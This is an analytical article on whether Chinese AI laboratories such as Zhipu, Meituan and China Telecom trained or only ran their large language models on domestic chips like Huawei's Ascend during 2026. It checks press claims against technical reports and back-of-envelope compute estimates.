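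Long training runs of deep networks can also become unstable. *Pangu Ultra* describes loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss that can permanently damage a model. To prevent them, the Pangu Team changed how Pangu Ultra's 94 layers rescale their intermediate results and started training from smaller random weights. The team reports no spikes in the entire pre-training. It also tested the new rescaling on a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The conventional version had clear spikes and scored 0.42 on a set of English tests, while the modified version scored 0.45.

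Such spikes also occur on Nvidia chips, so they are not a sign of bad hardware. But they are harder to diagnose on a less familiar chip, because a faulty kernel can produce the same jump in the loss as an unstable model. To check a suspect kernel, an engineer has to repeat part of the run with a different version of the operator or on another kind of chip. This is practical when the whole run takes a week, but much less so when thousands of chips sit idle during the search.

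## What Zhipu and other Chinese laboratories ran on domestic chips afterwards

When Zhipu released GLM-Image, a person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that Huawei's Ascend chips had proved effective for training smaller models of this kind. It was still unclear whether they could train Zhipu's flagship language models, such as the coming GLM-5. The hardware a laboratory chooses for its most expensive run is better evidence of its confidence in a chip than any announcement. Zhipu and its rivals made several such choices during the rest of 2026, though many were for inference rather than training, and headlines often didn't make the distinction clear.

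### What Zhipu used for GLM-5

Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, four weeks after GLM-Image. Training it took perhaps a hundred times as much computation as training GLM-Image's autoregressive module, so doing it on Ascend chips would have been a far stronger result. AI Productivity's *China's GLM-5 Matches Frontier Models on Key Benchmarks Using Zero Nvidia Chips* says Zhipu trained the model on 100,000 Ascend 910Bs. *GLM-5*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cites Reuters as reporting that Zhipu trained it entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore, but adds that Zhipu had not confirmed this.

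Reuters, citing Zhipu's statement, reported only that the company had developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference", including chips from Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. The phrase is awkward, and a hasty reader could take "developed using" to cover training. Caixin Global (2026) more clearly described Zhipu's work with Huawei and Moore Threads as inference adaptation. Zhipu itself wrote of deploying GLM-5 on Chinese chips. The mention of MindSpore probably came from the January news about GLM-Image.

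Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), written with Tsinghua University, does not name the training chips. Its account of training refers to GPUs throughout, but this is weak evidence against domestic chips, because the report also uses "GPU" for Chinese accelerators.

A problem in GLM-5's reinforcement learning gives clearer evidence of which chips Zhipu used. For each new token, GLM-5 uses a small component called an indexer to pick the 2,048 earlier tokens that matter most, and calculates attention only over those. During this training, one program generates the model's answers and another updates its parameters, and both should pick the same tokens. Zhipu's researchers found that CUDA versions of the selection operator could give different results for the same input, and that training deteriorated sharply after only a few steps. They switched to PyTorch's standard operator, which was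 slightly slower but consistent. Ascend chips can't run CUDA kernels, so these experiments must have used Nvidia hardware or one of the Chinese chips designed to accept converted CUDA code.

The researchers also used 8-bit floating-point numbers to generate answers faster during reinforcement learning. The 910B does not support that format, so this part of the work probably did not run on 910Bs.

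Both clues concern post-training, so neither settles which chips Zhipu used for pre-training. But Zhipu publicised training a small image model on Huawei servers, so it is unlikely to have kept quiet about doing the same with its flagship. It most likely trained GLM-5 mainly on Nvidia chips. The figure of 100,000 Ascend 910Bs is also implausible because that many chips, running at 30% of their peak speed, would have finished the pre-training in about a week. The job would have been 12 times as large as the biggest that Huawei has described on chips of this generation.

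### How GLM-5 ran on Ascend servers

Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to run on chips from seven Chinese companies. The paper *GLM-5* describes the Ascend version in the most detail.

The first obstacle was memory. GLM-5's 744 billion parameters take up about 1,490 gigabytes at two bytes each. Zhipu wanted to fit them into a single Atlas 800T A3, a newer server than the one it had used for GLM-Image, which has 1,024 gigabytes if it holds eight 910Cs. Zhipu therefore compressed the model's experts, which contain most of the parameters, to four bits per parameter and the attention layers to eight. The compressed model takes up between 372 and 744 gigabytes, probably nearer the lower figure. Training the same model at 16 bytes per parameter would require 11,900 gigabytes, or 12 such servers, not counting intermediate results.

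The second obstacle was the overhead of running many small operators, which had also slowed GLM-Image's training. Zhipu's engineers merged 13 of them, all used to prepare for attention, into one kernel that uses the cube and vector cores at the same time. They wrote another kernel for the indexer that calculates while fetching data. They also changed the inference software so that the host prepares the next step while the chip is still sending back its last result.

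Hardware also influenced the design of GLM-5. Zhipu's researchers note that DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) in its V3 model to suit Nvidia's H800, and that this number does not suit other chips. They cut the number by a third and made each head larger, which reduced the arithmetic needed to generate a token but left the arithmetic for training unchanged. The change therefore suggests that Zhipu expected to run GLM-5 on a variety of chips, but it is not evidence that Zhipu trained the model on them.

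According to the report, one Chinese server performs comparably to "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves deployment costs for long inputs. It is unclear what "dual-GPU" means here. The result would be excellent if it means two GPU servers, but poor if it means two GPUs, because matching them would have taken eight of Huawei's best chips.

### The first trillion-parameter model

Little had changed by the middle of the year. On 17 June, Shen (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that Chinese laboratories widely used domestic chips for inference, but that none of the country's top models were known to have been pre-trained on them. A growing number of laboratories were experimenting with moving the phases before inference to domestic hardware. The article's subject tags include GLM-Image, BitCPM-CANN, EvoPhys-World and LongCat-2.0-Preview.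 EvoPhys-World is listed alongside Peking University and the chipmaker Moore Threads, but this is too little information to judge its value as evidence.

LongCat-2.0-Preview was the most ambitious of these. Its developer, the delivery company Meituan, formed its LongCat team only in 2023. In April, GMT8 Press relayed a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, whose sources said the model had more than a trillion parameters and Meituan had trained it on 50,000 to 60,000 domestic cards. This is consistent with Shen's statement if "known" there means confirmed by the developer.

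Meituan confirmed this on 30 June, when it released the finished LongCat-2.0. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reported that Meituan had trained it from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips. The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes the company's phrase "end-to-end training and inference" and notes that this includes pre-training. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) called it the largest model so far to be fully trained on Chinese-made chips.

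This goes well beyond what Zhipu claimed in January, because Meituan started from random parameters, while GLM-Image's autoregressive module started from an existing language model. xyzlabs draws the same distinction in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* and notes that earlier milestones on domestic chips had often involved only further training of a finished model.

Meituan also gave the kind of training details that are missing for GLM-Image. Its model description, Meituan's *LongCat 2.0 bucket*, reports more than 35 trillion tokens of pre-training and "millions of accelerator-hours", with "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". A rollback is a return to an earlier saved copy of the model after training goes wrong. The description doesn't rule out spikes that recovered on their own, but it is still a strong claim about stability for a run this long.

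The two figures for scale are hard to reconcile. A cluster of 50,000 chips gets through a million accelerator-hours in 20 hours, so even ten million would take it just over eight days. The hours are plausible, because if LongCat-2.0 used 40 billion parameters per token, as GLM-5 does, pre-training on 35 trillion tokens would take about 10 million hours on 910Cs running at 30% of their peak. Meituan may therefore have used only part of the cluster for most of the run, and the rest for experiments, post-training or inference. Using 10,000 chips, for example, the run would take about six weeks, which is a different technical achievement from training on all 50,000 together for about a week.

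Meituan did not name the chipmaker and refers only to "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip built for one kind of task). According to xyzlabs, outsiders identified the chip as the Ascend 910C from clues such as 64 gigabytes of memory per die and network links of 200 gigabits per second. Both match Huawei's hardware, but neither Huawei nor Meituan has confirmed the identification. LongCat-2.0 is therefore good evidence that Chinese chips can train a very large model, though it is only probable that the chips were Ascends.

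The Decoder reported that the model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks from real software projects, above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A model at that level is hard to exclude from China's top group, so Shen's statement was out of date within two weeks.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that Chinese laboratories still did most of their frontier training on hardware of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, which they accessed through partners abroad. Practitioners at the AI conference in Shanghai that July repeatedly said that Huawei's accelerators were about two generations behind the leading international chips, and one called them "less than H100". Laboratories that used domestic chips also needed extra engineering time. At the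 same conference, Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 8,192 newer Ascend chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each chip.

### Zhipu's data centre and GLM-5.3-Flash

Zhipu added Chinese chips on a large scale over the summer. Its new one-gigawatt-class data centre, intended for training and developing its frontier models, was partly in operation by July, according to TechNode. The company also had several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. Clusters that large can handle serious training, but owning them doesn't show that Zhipu had trained a flagship model on one.

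The completed construction probably refers to buildings and power supply more than to installed chips. A 910B uses up to 400 watts. If host processors, networking and cooling need another 400 watts per chip, a gigawatt would power 1.25 million 910Bs, or fewer newer chips, which use more power. But according to figures that Chi and Xu cite in the Global Times, suppliers shipped only about 2.0 million data-centre accelerators of all makes in the first half of 2026. Zhipu could hardly have obtained more than half of them.

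In August, TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that Zhipu had activated more than 50,000 additional domestic chips for inference to meet rising demand. About two million people had registered for its API since early July.

Later that month Zhipu revealed that the anonymous model Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3-Flash. Ox Alpha had become the most popular model of the week on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models. Zhipu said in a statement carried by 东方财富网's *智谱：GLM-5.3-Flash跑在国产芯片上* (2026) that domestic chips had served all the requests during the test. *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), an article on the Chinese state news site China.org.cn, gives the number of chips as 100,000 and the model's size as 300 billion parameters. The claims about chips cover only the hardware that served the model,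 not the hardware Zhipu trained it on.

Running a model on 100,000 chips is much easier than training one on them. An inference service consists of many small groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. Unlike the chips in a training run, these groups do not have to wait for each other. If a chip fails, the service sends that group's requests to another group. Zhipu could therefore reach 100,000 chips by repeating one working installation.

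Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reported that Ox Alpha processed 23.2 trillion tokens in seven days on OpenRouter alone, twice as many as the nearest competitor, a DeepSeek model. Including OpenCode, a second platform that offered the model free of charge, the total exceeded 60 trillion. That is about 9 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 1,000 per second for each of 100,000 chips, counting both the text users sent and the replies. OpenCode had announced a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day, so the model used less than a tenth of that in its record week.

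### What the cost claims mean

Zhipu described the test as its first use of a Chinese chip cluster under heavy traffic. It claimed that efficiency and cost per token had reached levels comparable to mainstream Nvidia GPUs "at the cluster level". In its simplest form,

cost per token = hourly cost of the cluster ÷ tokens produced per hour

so a chip with half the speed at half the hourly cost does equally well. The claim can therefore be true even if each Chinese chip is much slower than its Nvidia counterpart. It also depends on how busy the chips are, since an idle chip costs nearly as much as a working one.

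Zhipu didn't disclose which Chinese chips and Nvidia GPUs it was comparing, and a comparison with an older GPU would mean much less than one with Blackwell. Graylin and colleagues had taken a less favourable view in July. They considered Huawei's large linked systems an expensive but workable way to speed up training, and much less effective at reducing the cost of inference. The low price of GLM-5.3-Flash, $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, doesn't show that Chinese chips reduce that cost, because Zhipu designed the model's architecture for low cost and the price may include a discount to attract customers.

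DeepSeek later published more specific figures for Ascend. On 1 December it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on these chips. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens per second, according to Chi and Xu. The wait was presumably this short because the service had already processed and stored most of the input. At off-peak prices, one card brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) per hour in revenue, before costs. Despite these caveats, the figures suggest that Ascend is usable for commercial inference. They also fit DeepSeek's reported decision in 2025 to use Huawei's chips for inference after failing to train on them.

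### Plans for training, and GLM-5.4

In July Zhipu was also considering developing its own chip. The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that Zhipu had made preliminary inquiries with Chinese chip design firms but had not chosen one. The processor would be optimised for running Zhipu's models, so this plan too was mainly for inference.

In September Zhipu raised about $5 billion, roughly $2 billion from new shares and $3 billion from bonds convertible into shares. 杨 (2026) reported in *智谱宣布完成约 50 亿美元融资，用于下一代 GLM 基础模型研发* that the company planned to spend the money on the next generation of GLM models, large-scale training and computing capacity. The plans include adapting models to domestic chips and developing operators for them, which implies that the existing operators are still insufficient.

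An investor's column published on 东方财富网 in November, *揭秘智谱的国产卡训练管线，一支150人的"闭关"远征军*, describes a separate unit of more than 150 people at Zhipu whose only task was to train the next generation of large models on domestic chips. Its work included moving CUDA operators to other chips, rebuilding the software that splits a model, and reproducing the accuracy of earlier training. The columnist also repeats a rumour, which he or she labels unconfirmed, that Zhipu and DeepSeek each planned to train a model with 5 trillion parameters on Chinese chips. The source is weak, and 东方财富网 disclaims responsibility for it. If the account of the unit is right, Zhipu had not yet worked out how to train a flagship model on domestic chips ten months after GLM-Image.

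GLM-5.4, which can interpret images and accepts up to a million tokens of input, reached subscribers to Zhipu's coding service on 23 November. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that Zhipu had not yet published a full technical introduction with the model's size or benchmark results. Zhipu planned to release the weights, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). On 3 December the model became available through the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed service that connects users to computing centres. *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网* (赵, 2026) describes a service for calling the finished model, so this is again inference. None of these reports names the chips used to train GLM-5.4.

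Zhipu calls GLM-5.4 its first flagship with a "Loop Transformer", a design in which data passes through the same layers several times, so the model does more arithmetic with the same number of parameters. Training it requires storing and exchanging fewer gradients for a given amount of arithmetic. This would suit Ascend chips, which have a lot of computing power relative to their memory and links, but it also saves memory on Nvidia chips, so the design isn't evidence of which chips Zhipu used to train the model.

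### The position in December 2026

By early December, at least two Chinese companies had reported fully pre-training large language models on domestic chips, and others were moving toward doing the same. Chi and Xu describe the first three cases in the table, and TechNode reported the fourth.

| Model | Developer | Domestic chips used for pre-training | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | about 50,000, maker not named | Released in June |
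| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Released in December |
| Seed-OSS series | ByteDance | maker and number not named | Pre-training complete |
| Next Qwen model | Alibaba | Alibaba's own chips | In training in November |

Xing4.1-Preview is the closest successor to GLM-Image, because China Telecom used both Ascend chips and MindSpore from pre-training to inference. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token, nearly twice as many as GLM-Image's autoregressive module. If it was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is a guess, its training took about 19 times as much computation as training that module on one trillion tokens. The cluster contained about as much silicon as 16,000 Ascend 910Bs, the chips in Zhipu's servers.

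China Telecom and Huawei changed the model's architecture to suit the chip, which they describe as strong in overall computing power but weaker in vector operations. This change and improvements to the training system together raised throughput by 15 to 30%. MindSpore's reported gains for GLM-Image were similar, so some of the same inefficiencies may have persisted on newer hardware. Chi and Xu attribute the hardware details to media reports. China Telecom is state-owned and has political as well as technical reasons to choose Huawei.

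ByteDance presents Seed-OSS, a series of open models, as experience for larger training runs later, which suggests that it had not yet moved its most demanding work to domestic chips. Alibaba used chips of its own design, so its effort provides little evidence about Huawei's.

Computing power was still scarce. In early December the founder of MiniMax, a rival of Zhipu, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed the low score on the shortage. MiniMax had adapted M4 to run on Chinese chips, but this eased the shortage only for inference.

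Zhipu had not publicly claimed to have pre-trained a flagship model on domestic chips. It had announced that its next model would be much larger than GLM-5.4, and 高 (2026), in *AI进化速递*, reported that a version with 3 trillion parameters might appear in December. Zhipu also does not seem to have released a successor to GLM-Image. Its later multimodal releases, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.4, are general models in the GLM-5 series, which Zhipu promoted for programming rather than image generation.
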